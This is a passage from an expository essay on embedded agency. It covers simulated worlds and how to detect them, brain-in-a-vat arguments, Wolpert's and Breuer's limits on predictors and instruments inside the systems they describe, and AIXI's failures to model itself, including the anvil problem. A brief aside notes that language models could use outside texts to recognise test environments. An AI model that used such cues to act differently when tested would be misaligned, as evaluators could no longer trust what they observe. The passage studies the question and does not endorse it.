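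Computing power can matter even when two agents press the same buttons and see the same display. Computer simulations usually get their chance events from a pseudo-random generator, which expands a short seed into a long stream of bits. Suppose the seed is 128 bits long and the agent can see a few hundred bits of the output. An agent with enough computing power to try all 2^128 seeds would find one that fits, which would almost never happen with truly random bits, and could then predict everything the generator does next. An agent with realistic computing power could not tell the bits from random ones. The builder could prevent the prediction by using a physical source of randomness.

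Small errors in the odds also add up. If coins land heads 50% of the time outside and 51% of the time in the vat, an agent can toss a coin 40,000 times and say "vat" if more than 50.5% are heads. It will be wrong about 2% of the time in either world. But if the vat's odds for any event at any single step are never off by more than δ, then over *T* steps no agent's chance of saying "vat" can differ between the two worlds by more than *T* × δ. With an error of one in a million and a stay of a thousand steps, the difference is at most one in a thousand. Even a superb reasoner can therefore fail to notice an approximate vat for a while, but the guarantee gets weaker the longer the agent stays. Rosas and colleagues restrict themselves to exact reproduction and warn that looser rules for merging states distort the interface.

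The test with the coin also assumes that the agent knows how coins behave outside. An agent that had spent its whole life in the vat would just conclude that coins land heads 51% of the time, and consider this a law of nature. To treat it as a leak, the agent would need some idea of what the outside is like, perhaps from memories or from texts written there. (Language models have plenty of such texts, which matters when developers put them in test environments.)

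A deeper assumption is that the world affects the agent only through the interface. In *Physical Unknowables*, Svozil describes a "cut" between observer and object, through which strings of zeros and ones pass, but he says the distinction between the two is purely conventional when the observer is part of the system it observes. For Alexei, who sits outside his video game, the cut runs through the screen and the controller. Emmy lives in her world and can catch a fever or get a knock on the head, either of which can change how she thinks as well as what she sees. A perfect vat for Emmy would have to reproduce those effects too. The equivalence result doesn't cover them unless we redraw the cut to put Emmy's brain on the world's side, and then it is hard to say which agent the interface belongs to.

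### What a lifelong brain in a vat could mean by "vat"

Philosophers mostly discuss the perfect vat and ask what it would do to our knowledge. In *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*, David Chalmers (2018) sets out the traditional skeptical argument, which goes back to Descartes. We can't know that an evil demon isn't producing all our sensory experiences. If we can't know that, we can't know that we have hands. So we can't know that we have hands, or anything else we believe about the external world. Interface equivalence supports the first premise, since no experience could count against a perfect deception.

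In *Brains in a vat*, a chapter of his 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History*, Hilary Putnam considers a version of the story in which all thinking beings are and always have been brains in a vat, and an automatic machine gives them their experiences. He argues that these brains couldn't even think that they were in a vat, because a word refers to a thing only if its speakers have the right sort of causal connection with it. He imagines an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like a drawing of Winston Churchill. The ant has never had anything to do with Churchill, so the trail isn't a picture of him.

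The brain's word "vat" is like the ant's trail, because the brain has never seen a vat or talked to anyone who has. If the word refers to anything, it refers to the vat-like images in the brain's experience, or to the parts of the program that cause them. When the brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it is thinking that it is a brain inside one of *those*. That is false, because in the world of its images it has a body and walks about. The sentence is also false when an ordinary person thinks it.

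Putnam's argument doesn't apply to someone whose brain a surgeon removed last night and put in a vat. That person learned the word "vat" from people who had seen vats, still means vats by it, and would be right to say "I am a brain in a vat". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat* therefore describes the argument as an apparent refutation of one version of the hypothesis.

Even for the lifelong version, it isn't clear how much knowledge the argument provides. It lets a speaker be sure that the sentence "I am not a brain in a vat" is true in the speaker's own language, but it doesn't show whether "vat" in that language refers to steel tanks or to patterns in a program. The brain might also be able to describe its situation in more general words. Perhaps a lifelong envatted brain could think "My world runs on something outside it" and be right, since that sentence doesn't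 mention vats or brains. I think this second objection to using Putnam's argument against scepticism is the more serious one, though it doesn't show that he is wrong about the word "vat".

### Real desks in a simulated world

Chalmers accepts that we can't know we aren't in a vat, but he denies that this undermines our knowledge of ordinary things. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics* he considers a counterpart of himself in a vat who believes that he is in Tucson, sitting at a desk and writing an article. Chalmers argues that, despite appearances, the counterpart isn't massively deluded, at least if he has always been in the vat.

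Chalmers's reason is that the vat hypothesis is a claim about what the world is made of. He divides it into three parts: physical processes are fundamentally computations, our minds are separate from those processes but interact with them, and beings outside our space and time created physical reality. Someone could accept all three and still believe that desks exist. When physicists found that desks are mostly empty space, people didn't conclude that there were no desks, and Chalmers thinks we should react the same way if we learned that atoms are made of bits.

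Chalmers bases this on a view he calls structuralism, on which physical things are whatever plays a certain structural role. Roughly, if something in the simulation has the causes and effects that a desk has, then it is a desk. *Structuralism as a response to skepticism* presents this as a more powerful reply to the sceptic than earlier ones, including those that relied on a theory of meaning like Putnam's. Putnam tries to show that if a brain has always been in a vat, its thought "I am in a vat" must be false, while Chalmers leaves open that we are in a simulation. In a reply to critics of his book *Reality+*, he holds that we can't know we aren't in one, but that if we are, the objects around us are still real.

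Chalmers's argument works only if the simulation has roughly the same causal structure as the world it simulates, and a matching interface doesn't guarantee this. In the guessing game, a player who believes the coin is already under the cup is right in one version and wrong in the other, although both versions have the same interface. Similarly, a heavily compressed vat might contain nothing that corresponds to the inside of a locked room until somebody opens the door. Its inhabitants would believe the furniture was there all along, and they could be wrong about that even if they always predicted correctly what they would see. Since they can't tell a compressed vat from a full one, they can't tell how many of their beliefs the argument protects.

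Knowledge of other people is harder for structuralism to secure than knowledge of furniture. Helton (2023) argues that structuralism doesn't secure our knowledge of other minds, even when combined with functionalism, the view that having a mind is a matter of how a system is organised and what it does. She concludes that structuralism saves far less of our knowledge of the world than we would hope. The builder of a compressed vat, for example, might reproduce everything a friend says and does in the agent's presence without reproducing what goes on in the friend's brain. Many of our everyday beliefs, such as the belief that a friend is in pain, are true only if the friend has a mind.

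A review of *Reality+* in the journal *Philosophy* raises the more general doubt that Chalmers may have answered one formulation of the sceptical problem and missed the problem itself. On his view, we can know that there is a chair in the room, because a chair made of bits would also be a chair. But we still don't know whether the chair is made of bits. For everyday purposes this hardly matters. A physicist in a simulation without leaks could learn that chairs are made of atoms and what laws the atoms follow, but no experiment would show whether the atoms were running on a computer.

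## A predictor and a measuring instrument inside the system they describe

The experimenter with the three-button machine needed only one press to learn its present state, and from then on she could predict every output. But she wasn't part of the machine. If her brain and notebook had been part of it, her predictions would have been events in the machine too, and some might have changed what she was predicting.

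The most famous perfect predictor has no body. In his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence, which later writers called Laplace's demon, that knows all the forces in nature and the position of everything at one instant, and can analyse all these data. Nothing in the past or future would be uncertain to it. In the terms of the Life board, the demon knows the law and the state, and has enough computing power to work out the future. Laplace offered it as an ideal that astronomy only faintly resembles, so he didn't need to explain where it would store its data, but a demon inside the universe would have to store them somewhere in it.

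### A machine that has to keep up with itself

In two 1950 papers, the philosopher Karl Popper considered a predictor of this kind, a physical machine inside the world it predicts. Svozil reports that the papers discuss a puzzle about Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, who is writing his autobiography. Shandy expects to publish two volumes a year, but these cover much less than a year of his life, so the unwritten part keeps growing. Bertrand Russell, who made a paradox out of this, pointed out that Shandy would eventually describe every day of his life if he lived forever. This doesn't help a predictor, because it has to finish describing a day before that day arrives.

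Suppose a machine predicts itself by simulating its own operation step by step, and each simulated step takes ten real ones. After 1,000 steps it has simulated its first 100, so it is 900 steps behind. After 10,000 steps it is 9,000 behind. A faster machine would fall behind in the same way, because it would also have more steps per second to simulate. To get ahead, the machine would have to simulate more than one of its own steps in each real step, and the steps it must simulate include those it spends simulating.

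The difficulty applies to complete running accounts, but many predictions skip the intermediate steps. Someone who knows that a clock ticks once every six steps can calculate with one division that it will have ticked 1,000 times by step 6,000. Similarly, Popper's machine can't have a complete and timely account of itself, but if it knows its own timetable, it can predict particular things well in advance, such as that it will be making a backup at midnight a year from now.

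Popper also applied the idea to science. *Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism* (1999) describes his claim that nobody inside the world can completely predict the growth of knowledge. If a physicist could write down today the theory she will discover next year, she would have discovered it today. This argument is a serious problem for what Popper called "scientific" determinism, the doctrine that a predictor inside the world could, in principle, foresee any event to any desired precision. But it doesn't show that the future is open. The fate of the R pentomino, for example, was already settled when Conway couldn't yet say what it was.

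### Telling people what they will do

A forecast can also fail because somebody hears it. Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, argued in 1960 that this limits what anyone can tell us about our own choices, even if the brain is completely mechanical.

Suppose a scientist monitors Ann's brain from the next room and works out that she will order tea. He doesn't show her the forecast, and she orders tea. His forecast was correct, but he had based it on the state of her brain when she hadn't read it. Reading it would have changed that state. She might have ordered tea anyway, but his calculation would no longer have given her a reason to expect that. MacKay concluded that a complete description of Ann's brain can be correct for the scientist without Ann being obliged to believe it, because it would stop being correct if she did.

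The scientist could try to account for the effect of telling her the prediction. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, rejects an earlier claim that a prediction about someone's future can't account for the effect of their learning it. He cites adaptive control theory, in which engineers design controllers that adjust to what they learn. He also cites Bellman's equations, which find the best action now, assuming the controller will respond well to whatever it learns later.

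Suppose a restaurant owner publishes a forecast of how full the restaurant will be tonight, and people who dislike crowds read it. If she forecasts *x* per cent, the actual figure is 90 − *x*/2. A forecast of 80 then produces 50, and a forecast of 40 produces 70, but a forecast of 60 produces 60. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in 1954 that some forecast will come true even after it is published, provided the response varies with the forecast without jumps. Ann's case is harder because she has only two options. If she has resolved to order coffee on hearing "tea", and tea on hearing "coffee", then whichever drink the scientist tells her she will order, the prediction will be false.

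Philosophers know this as the paradox of predictability. In a fully determined world, a good enough predictor should seemingly always succeed, yet a simple device can defeat any predictor by reading its forecast and doing the opposite. Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers replied in 2010 that determinism guarantees success only to an external predictor, one that is not part of the universe. An embedded predictor's forecasts help cause what happens, and determinism doesn't guarantee that at least one of the forecasts it could announce would come true. This seems right, and it removes the apparent contradiction. It leaves open how many of an embedded predictor's forecasts face this problem, since most of the world isn't affected by forecasts.

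### What counts as an inference device

David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist, looked for limits that apply to anything in the universe that acquires information, whether it predicts, observes, remembers or controls. He starts with the set *U* of all histories of the universe that its laws allow. Each member *u* is one entire history. A physical quantity is a function Γ that has a value Γ(*u*) in each history. For example, the state of the sky over Greenwich at noon is a quantity whose values might be "cloudy" and "clear".

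A forecasting device is part of the universe, so the universe's history *u* determines everything about it, including its set-up *X*(*u*) and its answer *Y*(*u*). The set-up includes the question the device is asked, and the answer is 1 for yes or −1 for no. In Wolpert's theory, an inference device is just the pair (*X*, *Y*), provided that each answer occurs in at least one history.

The device infers Γ if, for each value γ that Γ can take, there is a set-up *x* such that in every history with *X*(*u*) = *x*,

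*Y*(*u*) = 1 if Γ(*u*) = γ, and *Y*(*u*) = −1 if it doesn't.

For each possible value of Γ, some setup of the device guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does Γ have this value?"

Wolpert gives a tiny example with only three possible histories, which we can read as a record of weather forecasts:

| History | Question | Answer | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | Will it be cloudy? | yes | cloudy |
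| *b* | Will it be clear? | no | cloudy |
| *c* | Will it be cloudy? | no | clear |

This device infers the state of the sky because it has a set-up for each of the two questions and its answers are always correct. It doesn't have to be good at forecasting. In these three histories, nobody asks "Will it be clear?" on a day that turns out clear, so a device that always answers no to that question is always right. Wolpert's definition counts even answers that are right by accident. This makes his impossibility results stronger, because a device that can't meet such a lenient standard can't meet a stricter one.

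The definition also doesn't mention time, so the answer may come before the event, as in a forecast, or after it, as in an observation or a memory.

### Asking a device about its own answer

Wolpert's *first demon theorem* is that for every inference device there is some quantity the device does not infer. The proof uses the device's own answer, *Y*. To infer *Y*, the device would need a set-up for the question "Is your answer no?" In every history with that set-up, its answer would have to be yes if it was no, and no if it was yes. No such history is possible, so the device has no such set-up.

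The question can be less blatant. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, describes a computer in a deterministic, classical universe whose display shows yes or no at a certain moment, say noon. Let *G* be the set of all states of the universe at noon in which the display shows yes, and let *H* be the set of states that the laws turn these into by six o'clock. In the morning, somebody asks the computer, "Will the universe be outside *H* at six?"

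If the computer shows yes at noon, the universe is in *G*, so it will be in *H* at six, and the answer is wrong. If the computer shows no, the universe is outside *G* at noon. Classical laws never turn two different states into the same state, so the universe will also be outside *H* at six, and the answer is wrong again. *H* is an enormous list of arrangements of matter, and nobody reading it would easily see its connection to a computer.

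Giving the computer more time to answer doesn't help, even if the event is centuries away. Storing the correct answer in its memory beforehand doesn't help either, because the correct answer is by construction the opposite of what the display will show. The memory might contain "yes" while the display shows "no".

A person who had noticed the pattern could reverse the displayed answer and be right. Laplace could likewise build a second demon to answer the questions the first one can't, a third to answer those the second can't, and an overseer to choose among them. But the demons and their overseer together form a larger device with its own final answer, as do the computer and the person who reverses its answers. The theorem applies to that larger device too, though the quantity it fails on is different.

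The contrary program from the diagonal argument needed Kleene's recursion theorem to obtain its own text. Wolpert's devices don't need a description of themselves or the ability to refer to themselves, because the definition of inference covers every quantity in the universe, including a device's own answer.

### Two devices that try to infer each other

If a device can't infer its own answer, perhaps two devices could check each other. One device infers another if it infers the other's answer. Wolpert calls two devices *distinguishable* if each pair of set-ups, one from each device, can occur together in some history, so setting up one device never restricts how the other can be set up.

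The *second demon theorem* then reads: "No two distinguishable devices (*X*, *Y*) and (*X*′, *Y*′) can weakly infer each other." ("Weakly infer" is Wolpert's full term for inference as defined above.)

Alice and Bob can stand in for the two devices. If Bob infers Alice, he has a set-up in which he correctly answers "Is Alice's answer yes?", so his answer is always the same as hers. If Alice infers Bob, she has a set-up in which she correctly answers "Is Bob's answer no?", so her answer is always the opposite of his. Since Alice and Bob are distinguishable, some history contains both set-ups, and in that history their answers would have to be both the same and opposite.

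Wolpert also gives an example without people or computers. Each place on a rectangular grid represents one possible history and holds a purple particle and a yellow one, each with spin up or down. Choosing a row sets up the purple device, whose answer is the purple particle's spin. Choosing a column sets up the yellow device, whose answer is the yellow particle's spin. For the purple device to infer the yellow one, the two spins must match at every place in one row and be opposite at every place in another. Every column crosses both rows, so no column can have spins that all match or are all opposite. The yellow device would need a column of each kind to infer the purple one, so the two devices can't infer each other, however large the grid is.

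The purple device shows that one-way inference is possible. In any group of devices where each pair is distinguishable, at most one can infer all the others. Wolpert jokingly suggests the name "monotheism theorem" for this and a related result about devices that emulate each other. Three devices can infer one another in a ring, where *A* infers *B*, *B* infers *C* and *C* infers *A*, even when every pair is distinguishable. The ring is impossible if all combinations of the three set-ups can occur.

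Both theorems would hold in a finite universe with no quantum effects and no chaos (the growth of tiny differences in the starting state until they ruin a forecast). They would hold there even if machines could solve problems no ordinary computer can solve and signals could travel faster than light.

They do depend on requiring guaranteed success. Wolpert shows that the second theorem becomes "barely true" if we require only a high probability of being right. Suppose Alice and Bob both get the question "Is the other's answer yes?" 94% of the time, and both get "Is the other's answer no?" 2% of the time. In the remaining 4% they get different questions. Every combination of questions can occur, so Alice and Bob are still distinguishable. They can both be right whenever they get the same question, and when the questions differ, only one of them has to be wrong. If they share these failures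 equally, each is right 98% of the time. By making different questions rarer, we can bring both accuracies as close to 100% as we like.

This works because the questions are nearly always the same. If a separate fair coin toss chooses each person's question, Alice and Bob will get different questions half the time, and at least one of them will be wrong whenever they do. Their error rates must then add up to at least 50%, so if they do equally well, neither can be right more than three times in four. Wolpert expresses this trade-off as a limit on the product of two accuracy scores. He notes that it resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, although his theory contains no distances or times and so can't yet express an equivalent of that principle.

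### How much the demon loses

The quantity that a device cannot infer is defined in terms of that device's own answer, and other devices may infer it easily. Someone who looks at the computer at noon and sees "no" can tell that the universe will be outside *H* at six. Wolpert proves that for any quantity there is a device that infers it, though "device" here means only a pair of functions, and the proof doesn't show how to build one. So the first demon theorem shows that each device has some quantity it cannot infer, but it doesn't identify any fact that is unknowable for everyone.

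The laws of nature aren't in that blind spot. A quantity in Wolpert's sense has to take at least two values across the histories in *U*, but those histories all obey the same laws, so the law isn't a quantity. We could enlarge *U* to include the histories of boards under each of the 262,144 rules that a learner on the board might consider. A device that had seen all 18 situations could then correctly answer "Is this the rule?" for any rule on the list. Its answer wouldn't change the rule, so there would be no contradiction.

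Wolpert says only that Laplace was wrong in a limited sense. He describes the proofs as almost trivial but finds their implications interesting. They imply that no being inside the universe can be sure of answering every yes-or-no question about it correctly, so a demon inside the universe could not be omniscient. It might still know the laws, and it might predict eclipses, the weather and other people's elections without error. Laplace claimed more than this, but only for an intelligence that he never placed inside the universe.

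### An instrument that is part of what it measures

The demon theorems use questions chosen to make a device's answer wrong, but a measuring instrument inside a system has a limit even without such questions. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proves that an observer can't distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they develop deterministically or partly by chance.

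The theorem assumes that the observer is a physical part of the system, so a full description of the system includes the observer. As *Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* explains, the theorem treats a measurement as a rule that takes states of the system to states of the observer. Whatever the observer finds out must affect its own state. The system must also contain something besides the observer that can vary while the observer stays the same. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) concludes that the observer can't tell two states of the whole system apart if its own state is the same in both, and that at least one such pair always exists.

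For example, a system made up of a dial with three readings and a lamp that is on or off has 3 × 2 = 6 states. The dial has to record whatever the measurement reveals, but its three readings can't distinguish all six states. It reads 2, for instance, in one state where the lamp is on and in another where it is off. A dial with six readings would still have too few, because the system would then have twelve states.

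The dial can still measure the lamp. Suppose a wire moves the dial to 1 if the lamp is on, and to 2 if it is off. An observer who knows that the wire has just set the dial can read 1 and correctly conclude that the whole system is in the state "1, on". The observer then knows the present state completely, but this method can identify only two of the six states. If the lamp then burns out and the dial doesn't move, the system is in the state "1, off", but the observer who looks at the dial will still conclude that it is in "1, on".

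So far this is the same counting argument as for a mind that keeps records on some of the squares of a board. Breuer's argument also covers instruments with infinitely many readings, where counting doesn't help. If two pointers can stop anywhere between 0 and 1, and they stand at 0.1234… and 0.5678…, the single number 0.15263748… encodes both positions by alternating their digits. One pointer therefore has enough positions to encode where both were a moment ago. But if the second pointer can move while the first stays still, two different present states of the pair still look the same to anyone who sees only the first pointer.

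A second instrument outside the system could distinguish all six states of the dial and the lamp. The lamp and the two instruments would then make up a bigger system, and neither instrument could distinguish all of that system's states.

Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, reaches a similar conclusion about self-observation by a diagonal argument. Aerts considers properties that a system definitely either has or lacks. A perfect observer of such a property must end up in a state that means yes if the system has it and no if it doesn't, and must also be able to test for the opposite property by swapping the two answers. Every observer has some properties of this kind that it can't observe perfectly. This argument is closer to Wolpert's, because the limit comes from the two possible answers rather than from the number of states.

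Two quantum systems can be entangled, which means that measurements on them show correlations that no separate description of each system can account for. Breuer also concludes from his theorem that an observer that is one of the two systems can't measure these correlations, often called Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen correlations. *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements* (Breuer, 1996) applies this to the moment of measurement. If an apparatus measures a system in a superposition of two states, quantum theory can describe the apparatus and the system together as a superposition too. This description contains interference terms, which distinguish a superposition from ordinary uncertainty about which of two states is real. Breuer argues that the apparatus can't determine whether those terms are there, and might systematically mistake the superposition for ordinary uncertainty.

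*Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* disputes this application. It agrees that the theorem is valid for classical and quantum measurements, but argues that the theorem's main condition fails in this case and that the observer could therefore tell the difference from inside. The example with the dial and the lamp doesn't depend on this dispute.

### Adding a part that watches the rest

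One natural response to Breuer is to give the system a better monitor. Many machines and living things seem to have one. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024), in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, note that ideas of self-observation, self-representation and self-control appear in fields as different as immunology and robotics, and they ask whether these ideas make sense for physical systems in general. They assume a generic model of physical interaction in which two systems influence each other only by exchanging a finite number of bits across their shared boundary. The system under study has a "meta-level" component that observes, represents or controls the system.

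Fields and colleagues prove a theorem and several corollaries that severely restrict all three ideas. In particular, making the meta-level component more powerful cannot, even in principle, give the system a complete representation of itself.

A robot with a built-in monitor roughly illustrates the difficulty. The monitor gets information about the robot's other parts only through certain wires, so it can't detect anything that never affects the signals on them, just as the experimenter couldn't detect the red and green colours in the six-state box. Even within a single machine, then, one part gets information about another only through an interface. An engineer can add more wires and a bigger processor to handle the signals, but the processor is also part of the robot, so there is more to represent. Adding a second monitor to track the first leaves the same problem, because the second would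 also need to be monitored.

The theorem concerns complete representation, so it is no reason to leave out the monitor. A robot can reliably detect that its battery is low or that a wheel has jammed, and for most purposes it needs only a short list of such facts. The designer has to choose those facts, and a fault nobody anticipated may not affect any signal the monitor receives.

### Copying a program and copying a state

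The recursion theorem allows a machine to contain its own complete program, and none of these results rules that out. A program can be much smaller than the memory of the machine that runs it. If the program takes up 10,000 bits of a million-bit memory, adding a second copy still leaves 980,000 bits for everything else. The copy stays correct while the machine runs, as long as the program doesn't rewrite itself.

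A copy of the machine's whole memory would leave no room for anything else, just like a mind's full record of its own squares. A hibernating laptop avoids this problem by saving the contents of its main memory to its disk, so that it can later resume where it stopped. This works because the disk has spare room and the laptop does almost nothing else in the meantime. The saved file doesn't include a full copy of the disk, which is also part of the laptop. The file also describes a past moment by the time the laptop wakes up and reads it. If the owner has since carried the laptop onto a train, the file contains no trace of that.

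## AIXI, a learner that leaves itself out of its world

Wolpert's and Breuer's limits apply to devices that are part of the world they describe. They don't apply to AIXI, the best-known mathematical ideal of a learner, because it is outside its world. AIXI has unlimited computing power and considers every world that a computer program could generate, but none of those worlds contains AIXI itself.

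### Weighing every program

AIXI learns by a method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. **Solomonoff induction** predicts the next bit of a string *x* from all the programs that could have printed *x*. Take a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and let ℓ(*p*) be the length of program *p* in bits. Then

*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^−ℓ(*p*), added up over every program *p* whose output begins with *x*

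*M*(*x*) is the chance that the computer's output will begin with *x* if we choose its program by tossing a coin for each bit. The probability that the next bit is *b* is *M*(*xb*) / *M*(*x*).

Suppose the learner has seen 010101 and only three programs fit. (On a real universal computer, infinitely many would.)

| Program | Length | Relative weight | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 01 forever | 10 bits | 16 | 0 |
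| Print 01 three times, then stop | 12 bits | 4 | nothing |
| Print 01 three times, then 1 forever | 14 bits | 1 | 1 |

The next bit is 0 with probability 16/21, or about 76%, and 1 with probability 1/21. The remaining 4/21 is the probability that the string ends here. At every step, some programs stop or get stuck in a loop, so *M*'s probabilities for 0 and 1 always add up to less than one, which causes trouble later.

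Solomonoff's main result is that if bits come from a probability distribution a computer can calculate, *M*'s predictions converge on the true probabilities with probability 1 (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011, *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*). The earlier bound on a Bayesian learner's loss also applies. If the shortest program for the true distribution has *K* bits, *M* loses at most about *K* bits more than someone who knew the distribution from the start. Using a different universal computer would change this bound by only a fixed number of bits.

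### From predictions to actions

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 to extend this method to an agent that acts. At each step *t* the agent takes an action *a*_t and receives a percept *e*_t, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward *r*_t. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes the environment as a Turing machine with two one-way tapes, one that brings in the agent's actions and one that carries out the percepts. A hypothesis *ν* gives the probability of any series of percepts for any series of actions, so it specifies an interface in the earlier sense. AIXI mixes these hypotheses as Solomonoff mixed programs:

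*ξ*(*e*₁…*e*_t ‖ *a*₁…*a*_t) = Σ 2^−*K*(*ν*) × *ν*(*e*₁…*e*_t ‖ *a*₁…*a*_t), added up over all *ν*

where *K*(*ν*) is the length of the shortest program for *ν*. If the last move is number *m*, AIXI's next action is the *a*_t that achieves the maximum in

max over *a*_t, Σ over *e*_t, … max over *a*_m, Σ over *e*_m of (*r*_t + … + *r*_m) × *ξ*(*e*₁…*e*_m ‖ *a*₁…*a*_m)

The formula works backwards from the last move, taking the best action at each step and averaging over the percepts that might follow. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes the main idea as putting *ξ* in place of the unknown true environment in Bellman's equations. If there is no last move, the agent can discount later rewards so that the total stays finite, as in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011).

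For example, suppose AIXI has ten moves left and two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 0.6 every time. The right lever either gives 1 every time, with probability 1/4, or always gives nothing. If only one move remained, AIXI would pull the left lever. With ten moves, it does better to try the right lever once and switch to the left one if it gets nothing. This plan yields an average total reward of 1/4 × 10 + 3/4 × 9 × 0.6 = 6.55, against 6 for always pulling left. The calculation assumes that AIXI will switch.

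### What "optimal" means here

People often call AIXI the optimal agent, partly because no agent has a higher expected reward if nature picks the environment at random with the probabilities in *ξ*. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this result is close to a restatement of AIXI's definition. AIXI may still act badly forever in a particular environment.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) recounts Jan Leike and Hutter's example of what they called the dogmatic prior. Suppose AIXI starts out nearly certain that pulling the right lever even once will cut its reward to zero forever. It will always pull the left lever, which gives the reward it expects, so it will never correct its belief about the right one. AIXI's prior depends on the choice of universal computer, and some choices make a belief like this one "simple". Leike and Hutter showed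 that such a choice can make AIXI follow any computable policy, as long as the policy's reward isn't too low.

So the choice of universal computer adds only a fixed number of bits to a predictor's loss, but it can deprive an agent of nearly all the reward it could have earned. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, while an agent that never tries an action may never learn what the action would have done. One remedy is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities and, for a while, acts as would be best in that environment. Demski and Garrabrant report that a version of AIXI with this change acts optimally in the long run in any environment that behaves like a Turing machine with access to random bits. That guarantee requires the true environment to be in the hypothesis class, whereas the bound on *M*'s loss relative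 to each of its hypotheses holds even if the true environment is outside the class.

### Why AIXI is not on its own list

No program can calculate *M*'s predictions. If one could, we could write a second program that calculates *M*'s prediction at every step and prints the bit to which *M* assigns the lower probability. Its output would be computable, so by Solomonoff's result *M* would eventually have to assign each next bit a probability near 1. But *M* would give every printed bit a probability of at most 1/2, which is a contradiction.

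A program can approach *M*(*x*) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding the weight of each one that prints *x*. The total never goes down, but nobody can tell how far it still has to rise. AIXI's hypothesis class contains all the environments whose probabilities a program can approach from below.

AIXI's own choices don't meet even this standard. To choose between two actions, AIXI must know which has the higher expected reward, and the estimates can move in either direction as more programs finish. The action with the higher estimate may change many times, and if the two are nearly equal, there may be no point at which an observer could tell which is better. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, therefore place AIXI at a higher level of incomputability than its environments. Even a program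 that can revise its answer any finite number of times before settling may be unable to compute AIXI exactly.

Practical versions of AIXI have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose one considers only environments whose programs are at most 20 bits long and take at most 1,000 steps per move. It has about two million programs to run (there are 2^21 − 1 strings of up to 20 bits), so a single move can take about two billion steps. Unless someone finds a drastic shortcut, it's far too slow to be one of the programs it considers.

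None of this matters if AIXI is the only agent of its kind and its world never touches its workings, because then it only needs to model what is on the other side of its tapes. But Meulemans and colleagues point out that its environment might include another AIXI, in which case the true environment may be missing from the hypothesis class, and any analysis that assumes it's there no longer applies. Whether it is missing depends on what the second AIXI does. If the second AIXI always presses the same button, a very short program describes its behaviour. But its moves might depend on comparisons that no program can settle, perhaps because it's trying to predict the first AIXI. The first can then only do about as well as the best approximation in its hypothesis class.

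### An anvil above the computer

The other case is a world that contains AIXI's own hardware. In *Anvil Problem*, Fox traces the standard example to a March 2008 comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, under a blog post now on the forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky claimed that AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its own head to see what happened, because it can't conceive of anything in the outside world changing its computations.

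Suppose, impossibly, that AIXI runs on a computer in a workshop, where it controls a robot arm and there's an anvil on a high shelf. It can study the computer's circuits through a camera and predict that a falling anvil would flatten them. But every environment on AIXI's list reads AIXI's actions from an input tape, and those actions keep arriving whatever happens to the computer. As Fox puts it, AIXI's definition assumes that it will go on choosing the best action even after something has predictably destroyed or changed its implementation. The plan with the levers relied on the same assumption, because it needed AIXI to switch back.

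AIXI could still have reasons to leave the anvil alone. Its list includes worlds where the arm goes limp and the reward falls to zero once the anvil lands, and it would avoid that outcome as it avoids any other low reward. But the list also includes worlds where the workshop carries on as before, and because AIXI has never seen its computer crushed, its experience may not favour the first kind. A person in the same position could argue that the anvil would crush her brain and that her thinking depends on her brain. AIXI can learn that the anvil would crush its computer, but not that its thinking depends on the computer. Its engineers could partly make up for this by lowering the reward whenever something heavy comes near the computer, which would work rather like pain.

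Fox's page also mentions an argument that a careful redefinition of AIXI could fix the problem in practice. AIXI's definition doesn't fully specify what it should do after an action it wouldn't have chosen. The obvious rule is to accept the action and carry on. AIXI then learns nothing about its hardware, because it treats whatever changed the action as outside the world it is modeling. Under the alternative rule, AIXI works out what it would have done and treats that as its real action. If engineers gently heat its chip and the arm goes left when AIXI had calculated that it should go right, AIXI has to explain the mismatch as a fact about the world. It could learn that heating the chip scrambles its movements, and infer that crushing the chip would scramble them permanently.

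This seems a good reason to doubt that any agent like AIXI must eventually drop the anvil. But it depends on the engineers doing some harmless tampering first, and AIXI learns from the tampering to protect the chip without learning that the chip does its thinking. An agent that knows its hardware only as something that can garble its movements has no obvious reason to expect a faster chip to improve its choices.

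### An agent made of bits on the world's tape

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) rebuilt the framework in two steps so that no part of the agent lies outside the world.

In the first step, the agent's code and memory are in the environment, but a separate machine with unlimited computing power still runs the code. At each step the agent proposes its own next program, and the environment determines which program it gets. Such an agent can in principle predict that people will update its code to give it new sensors, which Orseau and Ring say AIXI can't do. But the environment also has access to the code, so its rewards can depend on which agent it contains. For every agent, some environment always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1, so no agent can do as well as all the others in every environment, even in the long run.

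In the second step, the separate machine goes too, and the environment itself does the agent's computing. Orseau and Ring suggest picturing a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine reads and writes on this tape as it does on its other working tapes. The formula for the agent's value becomes very short:

*V*(*π*₁…*π*_{t−1}) = Σ *ρ*(*π*_t | *π*₁…*π*_{t−1}) × [*γ*_t *u*(*π*₁…*π*_t) + *V*(*π*₁…*π*_t)], added up over all *π*_t

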